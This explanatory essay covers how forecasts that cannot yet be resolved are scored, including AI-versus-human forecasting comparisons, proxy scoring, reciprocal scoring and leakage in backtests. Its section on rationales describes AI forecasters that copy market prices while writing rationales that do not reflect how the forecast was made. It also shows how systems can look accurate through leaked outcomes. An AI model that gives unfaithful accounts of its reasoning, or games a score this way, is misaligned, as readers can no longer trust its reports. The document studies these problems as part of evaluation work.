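# Judging forecasts and other claims that cannot be checked directly, and what written arguments add

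## Why some claims cannot be checked directly

A forecast is a claim about an event that has not happened yet, and forecasters usually attach a probability to it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that the Northbridge tunnel will open to traffic by 31 December 2027. A bus company reads that figure in 2026 and has to decide whether to order vehicles for the new route. It cannot look up the answer, because there isn't one yet. It can check how well the forecaster has done before, compare the figure with other people's, and read the forecaster's reasons if they were written down.

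Much of what researchers know about such claims comes from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions and the organisers score them later. One of the most cited, the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, ran from 2011 to 2015 with money from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the largest collections of forecasts with written reasons. Its organisers also identified the "superforecasters", the people with the best records. A tournament question needs a *resolution*, the point at which the organisers decide whether the event happened, using criteria they fixed beforehand. For the tunnel, the criteria might require public traffic in both directions and name the transport ministry's announcements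 as the source.

Many claims are never clearly resolved, and others are resolved too late to be useful. The obstacles to checking claims differ, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

### When the answer comes late

Anyone can check the tunnel forecast in January 2028, but the bus company has to order in 2026. People who want to rate a forecaster face the same delay. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) pointed out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that measuring GPT-4's accuracy on open questions would mean waiting for each question to resolve.

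Most research on forecasts of distant events is impractical because the outcomes take too long to arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that scientists do not want to wait fifty years for an experimental result, and that prediction markets don't fill the gap because gamblers do not want to wait that long for a payoff. The essay cites a single study of twenty-five-year forecasts, which covers only humans. Most evidence about forecasting skill therefore comes from short-term questions. ACE questions stayed open for weeks or months, and the questions in the spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus all concerned events resolving between January and May. Yet people want help with much longer horizons. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried one company's AI forecaster on a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections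 such as the common cold. A good record of forecasting next month's interest rates is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge such a project.

Start-ups can test an AI system's forecasts without waiting for new events by giving it a snapshot of old data and having it forecast something that has since happened. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that no human can do this. But the outcome can leak in through the training data or a search result, so that the system recalls what it appears to predict. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a forum post, gives this leakage as a reason to distrust papers that claim parity with superforecasters based on questions already resolved.

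### When the answer never comes

Nobody can check whether a tunnel would have opened in 2026 if the ministry had picked the other contractor, because the construction can't be rerun. A court faces the same problem when it predicts that a suspect will reoffend and jails him for that reason. Fluri and colleagues note that jailing him removes the chance to find out whether the prediction was right.

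Conditional forecasts mislead more easily because they look checkable. Suppose a forecaster writes, "If the ministry replaces the contractor in March 2027, the chance of opening on time is 30%." If the ministry keeps the contractor, the forecast lapses, and a prediction market has to refund the bets. If the ministry does replace the contractor, the forecast can be checked, but it may still mislead readers about whether the replacement helps. Ministries replace contractors when the works are going badly, so the low figure may reflect the state of the works and not the effect of the replacement. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of elections, where a party may win because the economy is already poor, and the poor economy then continues into its term. One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of such background facts and compare only cases where those facts are the same.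 Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for a machine. At least one company tries something close to this, although no study yet shows how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute has used Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to test forecasts about causes. A researcher can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and play on, which gives a comparison that nobody can make in the real world. It is unclear how much of the skill shown in the game carries over to ministries and contractors.

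Wording can also leave a claim without an answer. If a minister drives through the tunnel on 30 December 2027 and the gates then close until March, it is unclear whether the tunnel "opened to traffic". "The tunnel will transform the city" is even harder to check, because no event would clearly count against it. Organisers annul questions that have no fair resolution. Metaculus dropped annulled and otherwise troubled questions before it compared humans with machines in spring 2026, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public collection of forecasts, labels annulled questions alongside resolved ones. Published scores therefore describe performance on questions that were worded clearly enough to resolve.

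### When the judge cannot reach the answer

Sometimes the answer exists but the judge can't get at it. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, but no person can serve as the authority on whether a program was right to rate the position on move 20 as slightly better for White, because the best programs play far above human level. Fluri and colleagues chose chess for that reason. A lack of time can be as much of an obstacle as a lack of skill. An engineering audit that shows whether the tunnel's ventilation will pass inspection may already be in the ministry's files, but it is 900 pages long and the bus company has nobody to read it.

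Mathematics has an unusually good way round this, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a programming language such as Lean. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had worked out with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleep. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after several independent proof checkers had accepted it. Yet no human fully understands the proof, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard remarked in International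 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

When a program has checked a proof, people can be sure of the theorem without following the argument for it. Forecasts cannot be checked this way, because no program can certify that a probability of 45% follows from a sentence like "this contractor usually finishes late."

### Why one outcome cannot confirm a probability

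If the tunnel opens on 3 November 2027, that won't show whether the 45% forecast was right. Events given a 45% chance should happen slightly less than half the time, so the forecast is consistent with the tunnel either opening or staying shut. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

It can still produce a score. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The tunnel forecast scores (0.45 − 1)² = 0.3025 if the tunnel opens in time and (0.45 − 0)² = 0.2025 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Because raw scores depend heavily on how hard the question was, Karvetski and colleagues compare each forecast with the crowd's at the same moment, defined as the median of the preceding 11 forecasts by different people.

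Forecasters who want a good average Brier score over the long run have no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for the forecast's distance from the true chance, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*.

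*Calibration* is a property of a set of forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. In Astral Codex Ten's phrase, "a 95% prediction should be wrong 5% of the time." Calibration is worth having, but a calibrated forecaster can be useless. If 45% of large tunnels open on schedule, someone who says 45% about every tunnel is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which projects are likely to be late.

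Both measures require more questions than most people would guess. Suppose a series of events each have a true chance of 10%, and forecaster A says 10% every time while forecaster B says 20%. A's expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and B's is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.10. B's forecasts are double the true chance, but B's expected score is only 0.01 worse per question.

On any one question, the difference between their scores is much bigger than the average gap of 0.01. B scores better by 0.17 if the event happens, and A scores better by 0.03 if it doesn't. Since the event has a 10% chance of happening, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.06, six times the average gap. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, *n*, so the gap reaches two standard errors (a common minimum for taking a difference seriously) when 2 × 0.06/√*n*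 = 0.01, which gives *n* = 144.

Even with 144 questions, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors in about half of all such runs. With ten questions, B, the worse forecaster, comes out ahead about a quarter of the time, because two of the ten events happening is enough to put B in front.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If 144 tunnels all depend on the same scarce steel, one shortage delays them together, and the record provides little more evidence than a single question would. Astral Codex Ten reports a current dispute about whether errors in forecasting AI progress are linked in this way. Top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, within the year. Some experts suspect that the usual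 method, which starts from a historical rate and adjusts it slightly, fails in this field. Others think the misses are correlated and amount to one large error, which even good forecasters sometimes make. The misses are consistent with both explanations, and counting them as many separate failures would assume they are independent, which is the point in dispute.

### When the forecaster may be better than the judge

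Until recently, readers could assume that a machine's forecast was worse than a good human's. That assumption is no longer safe for short, well-specified questions, so judging forecasts has become pressing. A bus company or a minister's adviser may now be assessing forecasts from a system that forecasts better than they do. They will also have more forecasts to assess, because an AI forecaster answers on request, while a team of superforecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

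The best live comparison comes from Metaculus, which sets ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A head-to-head score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for that summer. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

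The spring result looks much like the contest between A and B. The Pros scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by wider margins. The 95% confidence interval for the average ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. With that much variation, it would take roughly 840 questions, or more than eight tournaments of that size, for a true gap of 1.25 to reach two standard errors. Metaculus rightly warns against reading the result as a tie, because the data fit a small human lead, a small machine lead, or neither. Individual humans still did well in the summer, when four of the ten Pros outranked every bot, down from nine in spring.

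The other main comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing benchmark. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters there. The leading system, from the firm Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024 and the institute extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the result, but the objection is fair. It does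 not apply to Metaculus, where the human forecasts are current. Good Judgment also cites a large human lead at Metaculus, but that lead had nearly disappeared by spring.

Open contests provide similar evidence. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

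This evidence seems to support near-parity between AI systems and human forecasters on short questions, not a clear AI lead. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten's essay, and the experts consulted for the essay still placed them below top superforecasters on such questions.

### What written reasons add

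When a reader can't check the outcome, and the author may be the better forecaster, the reader can still examine the author's reasons. The written reasons that accompany a forecast are called a *rationale*. For the tunnel, the rationale might be that the boring finished on schedule, but the contractor delivered its last two projects late, and safety inspections of such tunnels take about a year. Some rationales from AI systems are already public. Bright Line Watch publishes those of three companies' forecasters next to their probabilities. However, a well-written rationale does little to show that a forecast is accurate. Karvetski and colleagues observe that people can often tell when an explanation sounds detailed or persuasive, but these qualities do not necessarily indicate accuracy, so they grade rationales for particular patterns of reasoning.

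An *argument-based output* gives an answer together with the reasons for and against it, so that a reader can inspect each one. For the tunnel, it would give the 45% forecast and list the finished boring in favour and the contractor's record and the inspections against. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) describes a system that produces such an output by treating a forecast as a claim to be verified. Claim verification usually means deciding whether the evidence supports or refutes a statement, such as a line in a news report. Here the statement is about a future event, and the system estimates how plausible it is on present evidence. Several AI agents, each built on a large language model, separately collect or generate arguments on both sides and give each a weight. A program then merges arguments that make much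 the same point and calculates how strongly the whole set supports the claim.

"Verified" is a rather strong word here, since the procedure yields only a degree of support and the forecast about the tunnel could still be wrong. But the procedure does give readers something they can check today. In 2026, they can look up whether the contractor's last two projects ran late.

Gorur and colleagues complain that language models on their own "cannot faithfully explain or allow for the contestation of their own outputs". This complaint involves three requirements. An output is *transparent* if a reader can see the reasons and how they lead to the number. It is *contestable* if a reader can challenge a particular reason and the answer changes accordingly. For example, if the bus company shows that one of those two projects finished on time, the 45% should rise. A rationale is *faithful* if it reports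 what actually produced the answer.

A forecast can come with a clear rationale that does not reflect how the forecast was made. According to Good Judgment, an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. If such a system in effect copied a market price and then wrote a page about inflation and employment to accompany it, refuting the point about employment would not change the forecast. The *Financial Times* tested a different system on US interest-rate decisions, and one of that system's rationales included the admission that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If true, that admission was more useful to a reader than a page of economic argument, because the reader could then check how reliable the market was.

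## Scoring a forecast against a substitute for the outcome

Nobody can give the Northbridge forecast a Brier score until the tunnel opens or 2027 ends. A judge who wants a score before then has to substitute something for the outcome, such as the forecaster's results on other questions, a market price, another group's answers, or an old event with an outcome the judge already knows. With any of these, a bad forecast can score better than a good one, though the judge can often tell in advance when that is likely.

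### The forecaster's record

Most judges would start with the forecaster's record on resolved questions that resemble the tunnel question. They would average the forecaster's Brier scores on those questions and compare that average with other people's on the same questions. The comparison is useful only if the forecaster's skill on the old questions carries over to the new one.

Short-range questions often resolve soon enough for forecasts to be scored against the actual outcome. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, won the first two years of the ACE tournament. According to the forum post *Research summary prediction polling*, the team's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts across 200 questions. This measure is crude because a forecast of 51% earns the same credit as one of 99%.

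Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In June 2021, six years after ACE ended, they asked 17 of its superforecasters and 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and Covid cases. They expressed each person's error in standard deviations from a control group's average, so lower is better. The median was −0.87 for the superforecasters and −0.53 for ordinary participants competing for an accuracy prize. The superforecasters also spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, against 41 minutes for those participants, so some of the difference may be due to effort rather than skill.

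A judge also has to check which questions make up a forecaster's record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a count by the ForecastBench team, in which 3,353 of 6,402 questions concerned security and defence, nearly all of them from a single database of armed conflicts. A high average on that set is weak evidence of skill at forecasts about tunnels. Average Brier scores, where lower is better, also give little weight to skill on rare events. Suppose a set has 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the other questions scores 0.125 overall. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the error on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10, and so looks better.

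The forecaster with the best score in a large field may have gambled. Suppose 100 questions all come out "yes" if one party wins an evenly matched election and "no" if it loses. A forecaster who says 50% on every question scores 0.25. One who says 80% on every question scores either 0.04 or 0.64, which averages 0.34. If a few contestants gamble on each party, one of them will have the best score whoever wins the election, and a judge who hires that contestant gets someone with a worse expected score than the cautious forecaster. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

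There is much less evidence about long-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored judgments from 1988 and 1997 about what would happen over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Predictability generally fell with time, but at different rates for different subjects, so a judge cannot use a single adjustment to estimate long-range accuracy from a short-range record.

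Many older long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise 55%, to 6.35 billion, by 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was wrong if read as an exact figure but fairly good if read as an approximation. Other forecasts depend on statistics that agencies later stopped collecting reliably. A forum post, *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, argues that long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls. That seems too strong given the nuclear result.

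### Distance from a crowd or market price

If a prediction market is trading on the tunnel, the judge can treat its price as a stand-in for the outcome and score the forecaster on the squared difference between the forecast and the price. This requires no waiting or history, but it does require a market with informed traders, which may not exist for a local tunnel.

Suppose the market price is 60% and the true chance is 40%. If forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the market price, a forecaster who says 45% gets a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225, and someone who copies the market gets none. Scored against the true chance instead, the forecaster does better than the copier, with a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025 compared with 0.20² = 0.04.

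A crowd doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, however. Write the crowd's figure as *c* = *p* + *e*, where *p* is the true chance and *e* is the crowd's error. The squared distance between a forecast *f* and the crowd is then

(*f* − *c*)² = (*f* − *p*)² − 2(*f* − *p*)*e* + *e*².

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't change their order. If a forecaster's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, and the crowd is as likely to be too high as too low, the middle term averages out over many questions. Scoring against a noisy crowd can therefore rank independent forecasters correctly. The ranking can fail when forecasters share the crowd's errors. A forecaster who copies the crowd has exactly the crowd's error, so the whole expression is zero however wrong the crowd is.

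AI forecasters can easily copy human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that these are often in a model's training data or search results. For example, people had been posting bets and reasons since May 2023 on a market about whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If researchers grade forecasts on unresolved questions by their distance from the crowd's forecast, a system can get a perfect grade by looking up the market price.

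To fix this, they propose giving the system the market price openly and measuring how much it improves on that price. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use a score of this kind, (*c* − *Y*)² − (*f* − *Y*)², where *c* is the market's probability, *f* is the forecaster's, and *Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. With the market at 60% and the forecaster at 45%, the forecaster scores +0.1575 if the tunnel misses its date and −0.1425 if it opens in time. A forecaster who copies the market scores zero. But the formula contains *Y*, so the bus company can't calculate the score until the outcome is known. Before then, distance from the market is better used as a warning than as a grade. A forecaster 15 points below the market should be able to explain why.

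### Nearer questions and conditional questions

A judge can also score the forecaster on something that happens sooner. Suppose inspectors must decide by 30 June 2027 whether the tunnel's ventilation passes. The forecaster gives a 60% chance that it will pass, and says the tunnel has a 70% chance of opening on time if it does and a 7.5% chance if it doesn't. These figures fit the original forecast of 45%, since 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.45. By July the judge can score the 60% forecast, and the forecaster should have moved the forecast of an on-time opening to 70% or 7.5%, depending on the inspectors' decision.

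The nearer question has to bear strongly on the distant one. On the forecaster's own figures, the uncertainty about the opening, measured as *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.2475 today. After the inspection it will be either 0.21 or about 0.069, with an average of 0.154, so the result removes about 38% of the uncertainty on average. A question about whether the ministry will publish its annual report by June would be much less informative. If the chance of opening is 47% with the report and 42% without it, the answer removes only about a quarter of one per cent of the uncertainty. That question would resolve on time and could be scored, but the score would have almost nothing to do with the tunnel.

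The weakness is that all these links are forecasts too. In July the judge learns whether 60% was a reasonable figure for the inspection but still can't check the 70%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". They propose rating how informative a question is by asking forecasters to predict one another's ratings.

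People who disagree about the far future sometimes largely agree about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about threats to humanity, especially the long-run threat from AI. When two groups disagree mainly about the long run, scoring their short-run forecasts will do little to show which group to trust.

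In a conditional question, the condition may also carry information, as with the ministry that replaces its contractor only when works are going badly. *Reciprocal Scoring* addresses this by asking the forecaster for the chance of opening on time as things stand, and then for the chance if the ministry replaced the contractor today with everything else unchanged. Because the replacement is assumed, it is not evidence about how the works are going, and the difference between the two answers estimates its effect. This difference slightly understates the effect if the ministry might replace the contractor anyway, because the first answer already includes that possibility. A third question, about the chance if the ministry definitely keeps the contractor for now, gives a cleaner comparison. Nobody will observe both the outcome with the replacement and the outcome without it, so the judge needs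 a way to score answers that never resolve.

### Predicting another skilled group's median

Reciprocal scoring was designed for this situation. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth here as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. If every forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work hard on the question itself.

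Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same figure. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change.

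The paper rules out the lazy solutions by assuming that Anna always works hard, that the others know someone does, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone believes people who work hard will arrive at the same figure. Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie have to work hard as well.

Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomised test on questions that could be checked. The June 2021 survey divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy (median error −0.53), another competed for prizes based on closeness to the superforecasters' answers (−0.52), and a control group was given prizes at random (−0.34). The group predicting the superforecasters' answers was therefore about as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy, and both did better than the control group. On a secondary measure that used each person's whole range of estimates,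 reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61, *p* = 0.03).

This is good evidence that the incentive leads participants to put in effort, but weaker evidence for the hard cases, because participants had little reason to think superforecasters would be systematically wrong about next month's oil price.

The second study used questions that nobody can resolve. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from Covid under existing policy and under 13 alternatives, including a mask mandate, school closures and a $20 billion vaccine prize. The forecasters worked for two weeks, individually for the first four days. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the largest reduction in deaths from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home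 order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year.

The baseline forecasts, unlike the policy forecasts, could be checked. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but reported deaths that year had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Both teams made the same kind of mistake. A forecaster who had correctly forecast 379,000 for 2020 would have earned less than one who forecast 280,000.

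The method can't detect an error that all the forecasters share. The paper's model assumes that each forecaster receives a signal about the true value *θ*, and that these signals scatter around *θ*. Each person's best guess of the truth is then also their best guess of the average forecast, so they report it honestly. But if everyone reads the same over-optimistic epidemiology, the signals scatter around *θ* + *b*. If nobody knows about *b*, the forecasters behave as before, and the two medians agree but are both wrong by *b*. More forecasters and bigger prizes make the medians more precise without reducing this error.

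A forecaster who knows about *b*, or has any other private information, has an incentive to keep quiet about it. Karger and colleagues reply that if the other team is large, someone on it is likely to have found the same information. If each of 50 people on that team has an independent 10% chance of finding a foreign-language article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But with 12 people, about the size of the teams in the Covid study, it is 28%. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although they put the average difference at only about 15%.

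Two friends on opposite teams could also collude by agreeing on their answers. Anonymous membership and more than two teams make that harder. Reciprocal scoring seems a reasonable way to get careful work on questions whose answers can't be checked, but agreement between the teams is much better evidence that they made an effort than that their answers are true.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than people expected

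Reciprocal scoring requires forecasters whose skill is already established. Peer prediction, a broader family of methods, rewards people for answers that help predict other people's answers. Early versions required the organiser to know what respondents believed before forming their opinions. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* removed that requirement in 2004.

Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each possible answer. For the tunnel, an engineer might say "yes, it will open on time" and predict that 20% of colleagues will say yes. The score has two parts:

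score = ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + *α* Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*).

In the first part, the information score, *k* is the answer the respondent chose, *x̄ₖ* is the share of people who chose it, and *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. The second part, a sum over all possible answers *j*, rewards good predictions. In it, *yⱼ* is the respondent's own predicted share for answer *j*, and the sum reaches its maximum of zero when the predictions match the actual shares. The organiser sets how much the predictions count by choosing a positive number *α*.

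If 30% of engineers say yes when people predicted 20%, each engineer who said yes earns an information score of ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. Each engineer who said no earns ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. "Yes" is the minority view, but it earns more because it was more common than people expected.

Honest answers score better because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose the engineers all start out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of them privately expect an on-time opening. An engineer who expects one takes that as evidence for the 60% figure, raises its probability to 75%, and predicts that 50% will say yes. An engineer who doubts it predicts that 33% will.

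If everyone else is honest, the optimist can expect an information score of 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no. The doubter can expect 0.05 for saying no and −0.28 for saying yes. Neither gains by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

The result requires so many respondents that one person's answer hardly affects the averages, although later versions of the method relax this. Respondents must share the same starting beliefs about how opinions are distributed and update them by Bayes' rule. Two respondents must draw the same conclusion about others if and only if they hold the same opinion. Respondents must also expect everyone else to be honest and care only about their score. Even then, honesty isn't the only equilibrium, because the scores would be the same if everyone swapped "yes" and "no".

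Researchers have tried the method on real forecasts. MIT's project page *Bayesian truth serum* lists chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting among its uses, the last with funding from the ACE programme. But an honest answer can still be wrong. The formula doesn't use the tunnel's opening date, so if 60% of the engineers say yes because they all read the same misleading progress report, they will earn the same as if the report had been true. The bus company would learn what the engineers believe, but would still have to decide whether they are in a position to know.

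### Backtests with a simulated date

Start-ups test AI forecasters on events that have already happened, a method called *backtesting*. The system gets a simulated date, such as 1 March 2024, and because the outcomes are already known, researchers can score thousands of its forecasts in a day. Information from after that date can leak in through the questions as well as the search results and the model's training.

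The choice of questions for a test can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another revealed their answers this way. Test makers can avoid this by keeping only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

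Search is a bigger problem. Researchers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the simulated date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filter in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 resolved Metaculus questions and nearly 39,000 pages from Google. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly pointed to the answer, and for 41%, a page revealed it outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. In one case, the filter let through a 2016 article on North Korean missiles. The article itself contained no later information, but a "related articles" box beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

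They then gave the pages to a language model and asked it to forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page revealing the answer. With clean pages its Brier score was 0.242, about what it would have got by saying 50% every time. With only the pages that strongly suggested or revealed the answer, its score was 0.108, so a leak of this size could make a useless forecaster look excellent. The effect would be smaller on a typical set of questions, since these were chosen for their leaks. The same model also judged which pages leaked, although its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human readers.

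Researchers have responded with more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters search results by date, uses a language model to check them for information from after the simulated date, puts date limits on the system's other tools, and blocks the websites used to resolve the questions. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of the web saved before the simulated date, which would be safer. But some hindsight remains if a present-day search engine ranks the saved pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

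None of this helps if the model learned the outcome in training. Some researchers tell the model to ignore what it knows from after the simulated date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models by comparing questions that resolved before the models' training data ended with questions that resolved afterwards. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked worst on politics and geopolitics, closing 33%.

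Among the reasoning-optimised models, 98.8% of the written reasoning did not refer to later events, yet these models had larger gaps than the others. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a rationale into separate claims, dating each one, and regenerating the forecast from the claims that pass. This should catch leaks that appear in the text, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can also lean towards the right answer without writing anything that reveals the leak.

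Even a small shift towards the outcome distorts the score. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as pulling an honest forecast a fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error, so the Brier score falls by a fraction 1 − (1 − *w*)², which equals *w*(2 − *w*). A model that moves halfway gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. If the honest forecast was 45% and the event happened, moving halfway gives 72.5%, and the score improves from 0.3025 to about 0.076.

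The usual check for whether a model has memorized outcomes is to compare its scores on questions from before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie found that this check can wrongly suggest memorization. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their training data ended, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Those models couldn't have memorized the outcomes, but their background information was more up to date for the earlier events. The same objection applies to part of the evidence from Li and colleagues, who report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-5.1 on questions from late 2024, a period that only DeepSeek's training data covered. DeepSeek may have done better because it had memorized the outcomes, or only because it had more recent background information.

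Researchers need something from outside the backtest to separate the effect of background knowledge from that of leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same articles about 988 forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. Both copies gained the background, so any difference between them came from leaked outcomes. One article per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 articles improved it by 0.063. Most of the gain was on the hardest questions.

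With models already on the market, they looked for a sudden drop in performance at the date when the training data ended, since background knowledge should fade gradually. Four leading models showed no significant drop when compared with models from other families. GPT-5.5 did show one, of 0.078, when compared with real-time forecasts from earlier models in its family. They treat that figure as a sign of leakage at the boundary, not as a measure of how much each score was inflated, because the same method gave roughly double the true effect in their experiment with the two copies. The tests that found no drop could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more. Forecaster B, who doubled every probability in the earlier example, scored only 0.01 worse than A, so leakage too small to detect could easily reverse the order of two forecasters.

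Backtests are still useful during development for quickly checking whether a change is worth pursuing. For a claim that one forecaster is better than another, it is safest to use questions that resolve after the model's release, because the developer's stated training cutoff may be a few months too early. But researchers then have to wait for the outcomes, which the backtest was meant to avoid.

| Substitute | What it needs | What it cannot detect |
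|---|---|---|
| Past record | Many resolved questions like the new one | Skill that fails on other subjects or at longer horizons |
| Crowd or market price | Informed people who forecast independently | A forecaster who is right against the crowd |
| Nearer question | An early event that bears strongly on the distant one | An error in the assumed link between the events |
| Conditional question | A condition that comes true | Whether the condition caused the outcome |
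| Reciprocal scoring | Separate skilled groups that expect honest effort from each other | An error that both groups share |
| Bayesian truth serum | Many respondents with the same starting beliefs | An error that honest respondents share |
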